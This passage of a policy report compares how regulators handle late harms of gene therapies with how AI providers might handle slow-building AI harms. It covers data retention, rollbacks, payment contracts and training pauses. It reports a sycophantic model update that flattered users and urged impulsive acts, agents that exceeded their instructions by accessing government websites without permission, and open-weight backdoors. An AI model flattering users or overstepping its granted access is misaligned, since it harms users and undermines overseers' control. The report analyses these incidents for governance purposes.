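| Every released version of a hosted model, with its instructions and settings | Rerun old conversations | Low, though a model may have memorised personal data |
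| Each study participant's dates, hours, model versions and settings | Compare heavy and light users | High for teenagers, since settings may reveal a romantic role |
| Full conversations | See what the chatbot wrote to a particular person | Very high |
| The participant's friendships, mood and health before first use | Tell a new problem from an old one | High |
| The same facts about people who don't use the product | Estimate the background rate | High, for people who get nothing from the product |
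| Whether the colonoscopy aid was on, who examined the patient and what they found | Track each doctor's unaided skill | Moderate, for both doctors and patients |
| When an employer adopted AI, for which tasks, and whom it hired | Separate AI from the wider economy | Moderate for workers; firms also lose some secrecy |

The hardest decision is whether to keep full conversations. Like frozen tissue, they let investigators study questions that nobody thought of at the time. Monthly totals of hours are more like tissue in formalin, which is adequate for the expected questions but often useless for others. A teenager who exchanges 10,000 words a day with a chatbot produces about 22 megabytes of text a year, so ten years of conversations from 5,000 participants would take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard disk.

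But it would be terrible if stored records of teenagers' intimate conversations leaked. If the chance of a breach is 1 per cent a year, it is almost 10 per cent over ten years. Encryption helps, particularly if the provider and an independent body each hold part of the key, but some risk remains because the records are only useful if someone can open them.

The EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months. That minimum is long enough to investigate an accident but far too short for a harm that appears at age 25. European data protection law also bars companies from keeping personal data longer than they need it, with some allowance for research.

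The best compromise is probably to keep full conversations only for the few thousand volunteers in a long-term study, and to delete everyone else's on the normal schedule. Other users could download and keep a signed record of which versions they used and for how long. Many would lose it, and a young woman who had deleted hers could probably never show what the chatbot had written to her at 15. That is a loss for her, but keeping every teenager's conversations for ten years in case one of them needs theirs would be worse.

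The developer of an open-weight model can keep a copy of each release, a description of its training data and any secret fingerprint. These records involve little personal data, whereas registering everyone who downloads the model would intrude on many harmless users and miss anyone who got a copy from another user.

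## Acting when a late harm is found

When a gene therapy turns out to cause cancer, the regulator can protect future patients, and can help past ones by making sure doctors look for the cancer and treat it early. It can sometimes do both without taking the product off the market, as the history of CAR-T cell therapies shows. An AI company can withdraw a hosted model altogether, but that often does little for people the model has already harmed.

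### What a gene therapy regulator can still do

| Measure | Whom it helps | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial hold | Future patients | The sponsor stops treating new participants | Regenxbio's Hunter syndrome therapy, 2026 |
| Warning | Future patients | Doctors and patients learn of the risk before they decide | CAR-T therapies, 2024 |
| Narrower label | Future patients | Doctors keep the product for those with most to gain | Skysona, 2025 |
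| Suspension | Future patients | The company stops supplying the product | Elevidys, for about a week in 2025 |
| Recontact | Past patients | Treated patients or their doctors hear about the harm | Letters to European doctors about CAR-T |
| Closer monitoring | Past patients | Doctors look for the harm before it causes symptoms | Blood counts every three months after Skysona |
| Rescue treatment | Past patients | Doctors treat the harm itself | Stem cell transplants after Skysona |

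A regulator or company often has to stop treatment before anyone knows the cause of a harm. In February 2021 bluebird bio halted its trials of a lentiviral therapy for sickle cell disease because a participant had developed leukaemia. It also stopped selling Zynteglo, a treatment for another blood disorder that uses the same vector. Within weeks its researchers found that the vector had inserted in a gene with no known role in leukaemia, and the FDA lifted its hold in June. The alarm was probably false, and it made patients wait about four months. The delay was still reasonable, since doctors can resume infusions but can't reverse them. It would have done much more harm to patients likely to die within those months.

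Reaching past patients is slower. Manufacturers usually do it by writing to doctors. In a letter on the website of AIFA, Italy's medicines agency, the manufacturers of CAR-T therapies, in agreement with European regulators, advised doctors to monitor patients for life. Some patients are missed at every step. If 90 per cent of letters reach the right doctor, 80 per cent of those doctors can still find the patient, and 70 per cent of those patients come in, about half of all the patients are examined.

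### When early detection changes the outcome

Follow-up always produces knowledge that can help future patients, but it helps the participants only if doctors can do more about a harm found early than one found late.

Suppose 30 of 1,000 treated patients will develop a cancer. The survival rate is 80 per cent when doctors find the cancer early and 50 per cent when they find it through symptoms. If yearly tests catch 20 of the 30 cancers early, they save six lives (20 × (0.8 − 0.5)). If early treatment works no better than late treatment, the same tests save nobody and still cause worry and false alarms.

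Survival times after diagnosis can make early detection look more useful than it is. If a patient will die nine years after the therapy whatever doctors do, finding the cancer in year five instead of year seven doubles the recorded survival from two years to four without extending the patient's life. Investigators should therefore compare how many patients die in each group rather than survival times.

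Early detection probably helps with many of the cancers that gene therapy causes, though there are too few cases to measure the benefit. In the RGX-111 trial, a routine scan found the boy's brain tumour before he had symptoms, and surgeons can generally remove a small tumour more easily than a large one.

### CAR-T: a confirmed harm and a product still in use

In CAR-T therapies, an integrating vector adds a gene that helps a patient's T cells recognise cancer. The approved products treat blood cancers, mostly ones that have returned or resisted other drugs.

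The FDA opened its inquiry into later T-cell cancers with a notice on 28 November 2023, *BCMA-Directed or CD19-Directed Autologous Chimeric Antigen Receptor (CAR) T cell Immunotherapies*. According to BioSpace's *FDA Reveals More Details on 22 CAR-T Secondary Cancer Cases*, the agency knew of 22 cases by the end of that year, and American doctors had given more than 27,000 doses. Fourteen cases had enough data to analyse, and in all of them the cancer had appeared within two years of treatment. In three cases the cancer cells carried the added gene, so the therapy was probably involved.

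The FDA started changing the products' labels in January 2024. In April, it said that all six products then approved needed a boxed warning, its most serious kind (FDA, 2024). Doctors had reported cases after only five of the six, but all six work in much the same way. The FDA also reported that the cancers could appear within weeks of the infusion and that some patients had died. It advised doctors to monitor patients for life and, if a new cancer appeared, to ask the manufacturer how to send in samples.

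*Secondary malignancy of T-cell origin after CAR T-cell therapy* (Berg, Bakker and colleagues, 2025) describes a separate review by the European Medicines Agency (EMA). By April 2024 the EMA had 38 cases among about 42,500 treated patients.

| EMA's view of the therapy as the cause | Cases | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Probable | 7 | The cancer cells carried the added gene |
| Possible | 13 | No test results for the added gene |
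| Unlikely | 12 | Tests found little or none of the gene |
| No judgement yet | 6 | Unclear information or pending results |

Counting all 38 cases gives a rate of about one in 1,100 patients. Counting only the seven probable ones gives about one in 6,100.

The number of cases alone would not have established the risk. The 38 cases among 42,500 CAR-T patients amount to 0.09 per cent, and studies of similar patients who never had CAR-T suggest that fewer than 0.15 per cent later develop a T-cell cancer. The comparison is rough, because follow-up of many CAR-T patients was short and doctors don't report every case. But it shows no excess, so the evidence that the therapy can cause cancer comes mainly from the seven tumours that carried the gene.

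French doctors also had difficulty telling whether CAR-T had caused individual cancers. *Secondary cancer after CAR-T cell therapy* (Bassinet-Kiladjian, Grandvuillemin and colleagues, 2026) examines 20 later cancers of all kinds in 19 patients. Most of the patients had other risk factors, and the link to CAR-T was reasonably clear in only one case, a skin lymphoma in which doctors found CAR-T cells. AACR's *Risk of Secondary Cancers After CAR T Therapy* reports a study in which CAR-T patients were no more likely to develop a second cancer than patients who had other standard treatments.

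The EMA concluded that the benefits still outweighed the risks. For the patients it was considering, the decision isn't close. If CAR-T saves even 50 of every 1,000 people who would otherwise die of lymphoma, that far outweighs one additional cancer among them, even a fatal one.

Use of these therapies has grown since the warning. BioPharma Dive's *Cell therapy* reports that seven are on the American market and that studies now support giving them earlier in the disease. In November 2026 the FDA removed a restriction on one of them, Breyanzi, that had excluded patients with lymphoma of the central nervous system (Ryan, 2026, *FDA Removes Limitations of Use for Liso-Cel*).

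In June 2025 the FDA also ended the special safety programmes for CAR-T, which required hospitals to be certified and to keep tocilizumab, a drug for a dangerous immune reaction, immediately available. The FDA explained that doctors had become experienced at managing the therapies' side effects. But the programmes dealt with immune reactions and nerve problems soon after infusion, and had little to do with late cancers. The FDA (2025) continued to require manufacturers to study patients for 15 years, so the end of the programmes is not evidence that the cancer risk has gone away.

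The balance of benefit and risk could change as doctors try CAR-T on autoimmune diseases such as lupus. Many of these patients can expect to live for decades without the treatment, so a late cancer would take more years of life from them. The review *Chimeric antigen receptor T-cell therapy for rheumatic diseases* says nobody can yet estimate their long-term cancer risk, because few have had the treatment and follow-up is short. A regulator who accepted a risk of one in 1,000 for dying patients should decide again whether it is acceptable for this group.

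Monitoring also depends on doctors having a reason to collect evidence. According to Berg and colleagues, testing a tumour for the added gene usually makes no difference to the patient's treatment, and doctors had left half of the 38 tumours untested. The EMA therefore required manufacturers to set up a process for collecting and testing leftover samples. Without such a process, patients and hospitals would have to do extra work that almost entirely benefits other people.

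Some experimental CAR-T cells can be partly withdrawn because they contain a death switch, an extra gene that makes them die when doctors give a particular drug. Kariyawasam-Chavez (2026), in *Armored CAR T-Cell Therapy Produces Durable Complete Response in Pediatric Solid Tumors*, describes a treatment with this type of switch for a childhood liver cancer. The Cancer Letter's *City of Hope’s “plug-and-play” CAR T platform lets researchers update cells* (2026) reports an earlier-stage method for controlling and redirecting the cells after infusion. A death switch might destroy a cancer that grew from a modified cell and kept the gene, but it would not affect a cancer that grew from an unmodified cell.

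### Rolling back a hosted model

In April 2025 OpenAI restored an earlier version of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, after an update made it sycophantic, or too ready to flatter and agree with users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the updated model also endorsed users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday its staff could see a problem, and that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Few gene therapies can be undone in a comparable way, and none can be undone for every patient at once.

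Before release, several expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but its scores were good and the small group of users who tried it liked it. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy. It had also added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which were a poor surrogate for what was good for users because they can favour agreeable answers.

The rollback ended the exposure but could not help someone who had already acted on bad advice. OpenAI's account describes better testing and clearer announcements but mentions no effort to find the people affected.

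OpenAI could also act quickly because the fault was visible in the conversations and began on a known date. But emotional dependence might build up over a year, while a provider releases several versions. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in its first year. If researchers then found that users had become dependent, the company might have no earlier version that it knew to be harmless.

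### Retiring a model that people depend on

Withdrawal can itself cause harm. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on the same day. Many users protested, and some wrote that they had lost a friend or partner. Within days, OpenAI restored the model for paying customers. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, with about two weeks' notice, and said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. If ChatGPT had 100 million daily users, that would be 100,000 people.

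The most attached users complain the loudest, so we can't tell from the protests how common the distress was or how long it lasted. Keeping the model had risks too. Several families had sued OpenAI, alleging that GPT-4o had contributed to a relative's suicide. A provider in this position has to weigh harm to users who lose the model against harm to users who keep it, and the same people may be at risk of both.

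Doctors reduce the dose of some drugs gradually because stopping suddenly is dangerous, and a provider can withdraw an AI feature gradually too. In late 2025 Character.AI, a companion chatbot company, announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18. It limited them to two hours a day, then lowered the limit, and closed the feature about four weeks after the announcement. Nobody knows whether four weeks is long enough. A provider could find out with little effort by giving randomly chosen users a longer or shorter period and asking them a few months later how they are.

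### Acting on an open-weight model

A developer cannot recall copies of an open-weight model, so other people have to act. How well this works depends on whether the people running the model want the problem fixed.

If researchers find a backdoor, most users want it fixed because they are the likely victims. The response resembles a security update. The developer publishes a corrected version, sites that host the weights remove the old one or mark it as unsafe, and companies that offer the model as a service replace it. Criminals also learn about the backdoor from the announcement, so the developer should warn the largest hosts privately a few days earlier. Organisations that have forgotten they use the model will remain exposed.

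If the problem is misuse, the people misusing the model will ignore the warning. Suppose hosts that follow a request to remove a model account for 95 per cent of its use, but nearly all the criminals run their own copies. Removing the model from those hosts would inconvenience most legitimate users and stop hardly any crime.

The remaining option is to protect the targets. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes that governments require developers, hosting services, deployers and users to secure the systems they control. OpenAI also wants defenders to use AI to repair weaknesses before attackers everywhere have the same abilities. It sells such tools and competes with open models, so it has an interest in the proposal. The reasoning is still sound, because no model can exploit a repaired flaw, including models whose developers would never cooperate.

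### Halts, pauses and the European Commission's powers

In November 2026 OpenAI described its controls on frontier models in *Managing frontier AI risk*. It trains these models without internet access, and monitoring automatically stops a job if a model gets online. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), staff can halt the model output of a research job within 35 seconds of an order.

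That is fast for people but less so for software. About 1,200 agents communicated before the Hugging Face break-in. If each sent one command a second, they would send 42,000 in 35 seconds. Someone also has to notice the problem before giving the order, and noticing it may take much longer.

OpenAI paused work twice in 2026. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that one reason for the August pause was an unreleased model called Astra. OpenAI judged that Astra posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk under its own rules, which had committed the company to pausing development at that level. In September, OpenAI disclosed six more safety incidents and introduced a new process for reporting problems internally (Fried and Sabin, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, 2026).

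Later that month, OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models. Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the pause came after agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without permission. The company also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent and "didn't quite meet the bar".

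The August pause shows that a trigger written in advance can work, but a company can also change its triggers. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a commitment to pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It argued that if one developer stops while others continue, the less careful ones set the pace. That is a fair objection to pausing alone, and a reason for governments to set triggers that apply to every developer. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic also argued in August that its safeguards prevent the kind of misbehaviour that might make a pause necessary.

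Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate a general-purpose model, appoint independent experts to do so and request access to the model, as AI Act Service Desk's *Article 92* explains. Under AI Act Service Desk's *Article 93*, it can then request that the provider reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's sale, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that refuses can face a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

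These powers apply to providers of general-purpose models. They would not directly apply to a small company that builds a companion chatbot on somebody else's model. Medical device authorities handle the colonoscopy aid. The Commission could make the developer of an open-weight model stop offering the weights in Europe, but a recall would not retrieve the copies people had already downloaded.

| Action | What it stops | Does it reach harm already done? |
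|---|---|---|
| Rolling back a hosted model | Further use of the faulty version | No |
| Halting a research job | The job's further output | No |
| Pausing training or release | The arrival of a more capable model | No |
| Restricting or withdrawing a model in the EU | Further supply there | No |
| Warning past users | Some further harm | Partly, if they can still get help |
| Treatment, counselling or repeat examinations | Worsening of the harm | Yes |

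Developers and authorities have concentrated on the first four. This focus makes sense for attacks on computer networks, where the main task is to stop the attacker, but it leaves a large gap for harms that develop slowly.

### A response plan agreed before release

A provider and its regulator should agree before release on how they will respond to a late harm, while neither knows whose reputation the response will hurt. After release, the provider risks losing customers, and everyone can dispute which harms are serious. The plan should include triggers for a response, a named decision-maker and what exposed people will receive. It should also set out what evidence would allow a restriction to end, as the FDA's CAR-T safety programmes eventually did.

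OpenAI already has parts of such a plan. In its *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees them. The leaders therefore judge risks that could be very expensive for their own company to fix. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its duties under EU and Californian law, concerns catastrophic and systemic risks, so it probably would not apply to the gradual isolation of teenagers.

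In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI also argues that developers should have to prepare structured safety documents before they continue a frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. These documents could include a response plan. The Commission could make some plans binding under Article 93, which lets it turn a provider's commitments on systemic risk into legal obligations.

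The table applies the idea to the three deployments. Its thresholds are illustrations, and a real plan would need better evidence for them.

| | Open-weight model | Companion chatbot for teenagers | Colonoscopy aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger for a warning and inquiry | Credible report of a backdoor or of serious criminal use | After six months, users see friends less than the comparison group does | Unaided detection below 25 per cent in one quarter |
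| Trigger for restrictions | Independent testers confirm the problem | The gap remains at the next check | The same result in the next quarter |
| Restriction | Hosts withdraw a faulty version; the developer delays its next release | No new teenage users; shorter hours for existing ones | Doctors work regular sessions without the aid |
| Who decides | A national cybersecurity agency, with the developer bound in advance | An independent committee that sees the data before the provider | The hospital's safety board |
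| What exposed people receive | A public warning and help with repairs | Notice, a gradual ending, counselling and continued follow-up | Repeat examinations where a polyp may have gone unseen |

The colonoscopy thresholds show why a plan should have two levels of response. Suppose doctors normally find adenomas in 30 per cent of patients and do 400 unaided examinations a quarter. By chance alone, the rate will fall below 25 per cent in about 1.5 per cent of quarters, giving a 16 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in three years. Requiring two bad quarters in a row almost eliminates false alarms, but if the true rate has dropped to 25 per cent, the alarm will take a year and a half on average. The hospital should therefore respond to one bad quarter with a small step, such as reviewing videos, and change how doctors work only after a second in a row.

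This is also the deployment where early detection can help exposed people most, because polyps usually take years to become cancer. If a doctor's detection rate had fallen from 30 to 24 per cent, then in 300 unaided examinations the doctor would have missed adenomas in about 18 patients that he or she would once have found. Inviting all 300 patients back early would find many of these adenomas, though most would never have become dangerous and each examination carries a small risk of injury. The hospital could start with the patients at highest risk of cancer.

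Nobody can identify which users the chatbot harmed. If 13 per cent of users become isolated, compared with 10 per cent of similar teenagers without it, the chatbot is responsible for about 30 of the 130 isolated users in every 1,000. The provider should offer help to all 130, because almost none of them could prove that the chatbot was the cause. It is less clear what help would work. Counselling is the obvious choice, but researchers should test it while the first study is still running, so that a tested treatment exists if the study finds harm.

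The developer has to carry out most of the plan for the open-weight model before anything goes wrong. It can keep an up-to-date list of the main hosts, arrange a private channel for warnings, and commit in writing to delaying its next release if a problem is confirmed. That commitment gives the developer a reason to look for faults before publishing, though it protects nobody from the copies already in circulation. Most people defrauded with the model will get nothing from the plan, because nobody knows who they are.

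## Making payment depend on long-term results

Repeat examinations, counselling and repairs cost money, and ten years after a release the company responsible may not want to pay for them. Buyers of gene therapies have dealt with part of this problem through outcomes-based contracts, which protect whoever pays for the treatment if it doesn't work. These contracts do much less for patients harmed by the treatment, which limits what AI regulators can borrow from them.

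### Why insurers want to share the risk

An insurer can stop paying for a daily tablet when the tablet stops working, but it usually pays the whole price of a gene therapy before anyone knows how long the effect will last. bluebird bio launched Zynteglo, its treatment for the inherited blood disorder beta-thalassaemia, in the United States at $2.8 million. According to MedCity News (2022), the company justified this price by calculating that the burden of regular transfusions can reach $6.4 million per patient. The price may be reasonable if Zynteglo works for life, but if it fails after three years, the insurer has to pay for transfusions as well.

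A single claim can also upset a small insurer's budget. A health plan with 20,000 members who each pay $500 a month takes in $120 million a year, so treating one patient with Zynteglo would use more than 2 per cent of its annual income. An association of non-profit plans has warned that such claims can threaten a plan's survival (Shaw, 2026, *Experts Pitch National Risk Pool to Fund Gene Therapy Access*).

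Contracts share the risk in several ways.

| Contract | When the buyer pays | What happens if the treatment fails | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | Everything at the start | The maker returns a set share if failure comes before a deadline | Zynteglo, United States |
| Instalments | In parts, over months or years | The remaining payments stop | Zolgensma, Italy |
| Warranty | Everything at the start | The maker returns less the longer the treatment has worked | Roctavian, United States |
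| Adjustable price | Everything at the start | The price for later patients falls | Roctavian, Germany |

Instalments are safest for the buyer, who still holds the remaining money if the treatment fails. A refund or warranty is useful only if the maker can still pay.

### A worked example from Zynteglo

bluebird bio offered to refund up to 80 per cent of the price if a patient failed to become and stay free of transfusions within two years of the infusion. The table assumes the full 80 per cent.

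| What happens to the patient | Refund | Final price |
|---|---|---|
| Stays free of transfusions | None | $2.8 million |
| Treatment fails within two years | $2.24 million | $0.56 million |
| Treatment fails in year three | None | $2.8 million |
| Stays free of transfusions but develops blood cancer in year six | None | $2.8 million |

If treatment fails in 10 per cent of patients within two years, the average refund is $224,000 per patient and the expected price is $2.576 million. A simple discount of 8 per cent would give the insurer the same average price, but the refund arrives after a failure, when the insurer needs the money.

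The refund also helps when the two sides disagree about how well the treatment works. If the maker expects the treatment to fail in 10 per cent of patients but the insurer fears 30 per cent, the insurer expects to pay an average of $2.128 million per patient and the maker expects to earn $2.576 million. Both may be willing to sign, although they would have argued about a fixed price.

Two years was a defensible choice for detecting early failure. In bluebird's trials, 32 of the 36 patients who could be assessed became free of transfusions, and all 32 remained so at their last check, up to four years after treatment. Insurers can also see transfusions in their billing records. But a failure in year three costs the maker nothing, and the company itself calls for blood tests for at least 15 years in its safety information because of the risk of cancer.

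### Luxturna, Hemgenix and Roctavian

Luxturna, a gene therapy for an inherited form of blindness, went on sale in the United States in 2018 at $850,000 for both eyes. Its maker, Spark Therapeutics, offered rebates based on tests of each patient's sight. *Towards ethical drug pricing* reports that the tests took place 30 to 90 days after treatment, to see whether it had worked, and again at 30 months, to see whether the effect had lasted. The terms of such deals are usually confidential, so outsiders rarely learn how often a maker has had to pay.

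Hemgenix treats haemophilia B, in which the blood lacks a clotting protein called factor IX. It was the most expensive drug in the world when it reached the American market in 2022 at $3.5 million. In 2024 England's health service agreed to pay for it under a deal that ties payment to results. Four years after the infusion, 51 of the 54 patients in the main trial no longer needed regular preventive injections of factor IX.

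Roctavian, BioMarin's treatment for haemophilia A, has been less durable. It gives liver cells a gene for another clotting protein, factor VIII. *Engineered Factor VIII* reports that patients on the highest dose in an early trial averaged 64 per cent of normal factor VIII activity in the first year, 36 per cent in the second and 12.6 per cent by the seventh. In the larger trial that followed, 40 per cent of participants had factor VIII activity below 5 per cent of normal by the fourth year.

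The benefit lasted much longer in some patients than in others. *Treatment With Valoctocogene Roxaparvovec in a Patient With Severe Hemophilia A* (Herbst, Pezeshkpoor et al., 2026) describes a man who had needed no factor VIII infusions for six years. It also reports that 25 participants in the larger trial, or 18.7 per cent, had gone back to preventive treatment. When neither the payer nor the manufacturer can predict who will keep the benefit, a warranty for each patient makes sense.

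BioMarin offered insurers a refund that depended on how long its gene therapy worked. According to Managed Healthcare Executive (2023), it would refund up to the full price of $2.9 million if a patient didn't respond, and part of the price if the patient lost the response within four years. If the refund shrinks evenly over those four years, an insurer gets back $2.175 million when a patient loses the response after one year and $725,000 after three.

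German insurers negotiated a much lower price instead. BioPharma Dive reports that BioMarin would receive about $900,000 per patient. Under a contract lasting at least three years, BioMarin agreed that this price could rise or fall with results in the German haemophilia registry. The German terms were better for the buyer than the American list price unless the treatment failed within about 15 months. A large discount can protect a buyer better than a generous warranty, and the buyer receives it without anyone having to measure results.

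Roctavian sold poorly despite its warranty. BioMarin had once expected sales of $50 million to $150 million in 2023, but they came to $3.5 million, according to BioPharma Dive, which mentions doubts about the treatment's durability and the difficulty of getting patients treated. BioMarin withdrew it from the market in February 2026 after failing to find a buyer (BioMarin, 2026). The company said the decision had nothing to do with safety or efficacy and that it would honour its existing contracts. Those contracts repay insurers, but patients still couldn't count on a similar treatment, because antibodies against the vector would probably block it.

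### Instalments in Europe

Several European countries pay for CAR-T therapies in instalments. *Multidimensional Results and Reflections on CAR-T* gives the Italian terms. For tisagenlecleucel, hospitals pay 30 per cent at infusion, then 35 per cent at six months and another 35 per cent at 12 months if the treatment is working. For a rival product, axicabtagene ciloleucel, they pay nothing until six months after treatment. *How are health technology assessment bodies responding to the assessment challenges* reports that Spain pays 52 per cent at treatment and the rest at 18 months, and that Italy spreads the price of Zolgensma over four years. In Germany, one agreement for Zolgensma provides for a refund of up to 100 per cent, according to *Improving access to gene therapy for rare diseases*.

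Italy also has some of the best evidence on how much money outcomes-based contracts return to the buyer. Trotta, Guerrizio and colleagues (2023), in *Financial Outcomes of Managed Entry Agreements for Pharmaceuticals in Italy*, examined 30 medicines with such contracts from 2019 to 2021. Manufacturers paid back €74.5 million of the €2.5 billion the health service had spent on them. The median repayment was 3.3 per cent of spending, slightly less than under contracts based only on price or volume.

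Payback may be low because the medicines worked, because the standard for success in the contracts was too low, or because doctors didn't record failures. Most of the medicines in the full study were for cancer or immune disorders, and gene therapies may differ. Still, a health service that expects to recover 3 per cent should ask whether it could negotiate a 3 per cent discount instead, which would spare doctors the paperwork.

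The contracts might also be worthwhile for the evidence they produce. Belgium has used them for 57 rare-disease drugs, and every contract required the company to collect more data (Blonda, Facey and colleagues, 2025, *OP81 Outcome-Based Managed Entry Agreements For Rare Disease Therapies*). But an evaluation of earlier Belgian agreements, signed between 2010 and 2015, found that they had produced no evidence on the questions assessors had originally asked (cited in Trotta and colleagues). A contract needs to specify the study and who will carry it out, or the data may never arrive.

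### The American Medicaid scheme for sickle cell disease

The largest current American experiment with this kind of payment concerns sickle cell disease, an inherited disorder in which misshapen red blood cells block blood vessels and cause severe pain. Two gene therapies are available, Casgevy at $2.2 million and Lyfgenia at $3.1 million. Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes, covers about half of American patients, and each state runs its own.

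In the Cell and Gene Therapy Access Model, the federal Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) negotiates with the two manufacturers on behalf of the states. CMS (2025) announced that 33 states, Washington, D.C., and Puerto Rico were participating. CMS's *CGT Access Model Frequently Asked Questions* now lists 32 states, along with Washington, D.C., and Puerto Rico. Together they account for 84 per cent of Medicaid patients with the disease. The scheme runs until the end of 2035.

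In its invitation to manufacturers, CMS's *Cell and Gene Therapy (CGT) Access Model* (2024), the agency listed four outcomes of particular interest:

- whether the patient needs blood transfusions for the disease
- whether the patient needs medical care for a pain crisis
- the level of haemoglobin that resists sickling
- the patient's own account of pain, fatigue and quality of life

The final terms are confidential. WBHM's *Medicaid has a new way to pay for costly sickle cell treatment* reports that CMS, the manufacturers and two state Medicaid directors declined to reveal them, but Missouri's director defined success as having no pain crisis that leads to a hospital visit.

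Maryland expects to save more than $1 million per patient, according to Southern Maryland News Net's *Maryland Joins Federal Model to Improve Access and Savings*. Refunds for failure are unlikely to account for most of that. In trials about 90 per cent of patients had no such crises, so even a full refund of Lyfgenia's price for the other 10 per cent would save an average of only $310,000 per patient. The rest probably comes from discounts that the state gets whether or not the treatment works.

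Few people have been treated so far. Missouri, which has about 1,000 Medicaid patients with sickle cell disease, expected to treat 30 in the first three years but had treated fewer than ten by early 2026. Few hospitals offer the therapies, and patients first need chemotherapy and a long hospital stay. CMS will publish its first evaluation in 2027 at the earliest, so nobody can yet say whether the contracts have saved money or improved care. On 27 October 2026, without waiting for the results, the agency invited applications to add other therapies, as Shaw reports.

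### Why these contracts are hard to run

About one in five Americans leaves their health plan each year, according to Shaw. If everyone were equally likely to leave, an insurer would still cover 64 per cent of its treated patients after two years, 41 per cent after four and 4 per cent after 15. The insurer that paid for a treatment may therefore not know if the treatment has failed, and a competitor gets the savings if it works.

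At a conference in October 2026, speakers proposed a national pool that every insurer would pay into, with contracts that follow patients when they change plans. They assumed that 5 per cent of 90,000 sickle cell patients are eligible and that 5 per cent of those accept treatment, or 225 patients. At an average price of about $2 million after rebates, treating them would cost roughly $450 million, or 11 cents per insured person per month. That seems affordable, but it covers only one disease, and the cost would double if 10 per cent of eligible patients accepted treatment.

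The two sides also have to agree on what counts as success. *Who Should Track Gene Therapy Outcomes Long Term?* (Kariyawasam-Chavez, 2026) reports a debate about this among sickle cell specialists. Bill Hobbs of Vertex, which makes Casgevy, defended freedom from severe pain crises as the goal. Akshay Sharma of St. Jude Children's Research Hospital wanted a higher standard that includes organ function and survival. Sharma's measures matter more to patients in the long run, but they take years to observe. Counting hospital visits is quicker, but it misses crises that patients endure at home.

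American price-reporting rules were another obstacle. Drug companies must give Medicaid a price at least as good as the best one they give most other buyers. Under the old rules, if bluebird had refunded 80 per cent to a single private insurer, the remaining $560,000 could have become the best price for that quarter, and Medicaid programmes across the country could have claimed it. Since July 2022, a company that offers an outcomes-based contract to all states has been able to report several best prices, which largely removes the problem. Bluebird launched Zynteglo, with its 80 per cent refund, a few weeks after the change.

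Most contracts are also short. Trotta and colleagues say Italian ones generally last 24 months. Public payers have yearly budgets, and accounting rules can make it awkward to promise payments for later years. Manufacturers don't want to wait 15 years to know what they have earned.

### Missing benefit and late harm

A longer contract would not necessarily cover late harm, because these contracts pay out when the promised benefit is missing. A Zynteglo patient who develops blood cancer in year six but still doesn't need transfusions counts as a success under the contract. The insurer pays for the cancer care, and the family has to sue if it wants compensation. None of the four outcomes CMS listed for sickle cell disease directly measures cancer, although Lyfgenia carries a boxed warning about blood cancer.

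Payments that depend on survival incidentally cover some harm. *Securitization as a means to pay for cell and gene therapies* describes American payers buying Zolgensma in five annual installments of $425,000, which stop if the child dies. It also simulates a contract of $130,000 a year for up to 30 years, which the manufacturer could bundle and sell to investors to get its money early. If a patient died of a cancer caused by the treatment after 12 payments, the investors would lose the remaining $2.34 million. But the family would receive nothing, and the payments would not be reduced if the patient survived the cancer.

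The Medicaid scheme contains a better precedent. The chemotherapy that patients need before treatment usually makes them infertile, so CMS requires the manufacturers to pay for freezing eggs, sperm or reproductive tissue. They must also prepay at least five years of storage. CMS wrote that this requirement might show how manufacturers could fund the care of people harmed by their products. It works because the harm is predictable and the remedy has a known cost, which isn't true of most late harms.

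### Paying for AI by results

Some AI companies already charge by results, mainly in customer service. Since 2023, Intercom, which sells customer-service software, has charged 99 cents for each conversation its AI agent Fin resolves. It counts a conversation as resolved if the customer confirms that the answer helped, or leaves without asking for more help. Zendesk, a competitor, introduced a similar price in 2024. Salesforce began that year by charging $2 per conversation, whether or not its agent solved the problem.

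These prices depend on whether the buyer benefits within minutes or days. Suppose Fin resolves 6,000 conversations in a month, and in 300 of them the customer leaves with a wrong answer and never comes back. The buyer pays $5,940, including $297 for the wrong answers. If one of those customers later loses money by following the advice, the price doesn't change.

Paying the provider of a companion chatbot by results could even make the chatbot more harmful if the results are time spent or subscriptions renewed, because the provider could increase both by making users more dependent. A better measure, such as whether teenagers still see their friends, would take a long time to collect, and teenagers and their parents have no bargaining power to demand it.

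The colonoscopy aid is more promising, because the hospital that buys it also wants its doctors to keep their skills. A hospital that pays $100,000 a year could hold back $20,000 until tests with the software off show that detection has not fallen. The manufacturer would reasonably object that skill also depends on how often doctors practise unaided, so the contract could require the hospital to schedule that practice. Several hospitals would probably have to pool their results to get enough unaided examinations.

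### When a developer cannot pay for the harm

People defrauded by someone using an open-weight model have no contract with its developer, so no change to the price of the model will compensate them. Liability law can make the developer pay, but only up to what it owns.

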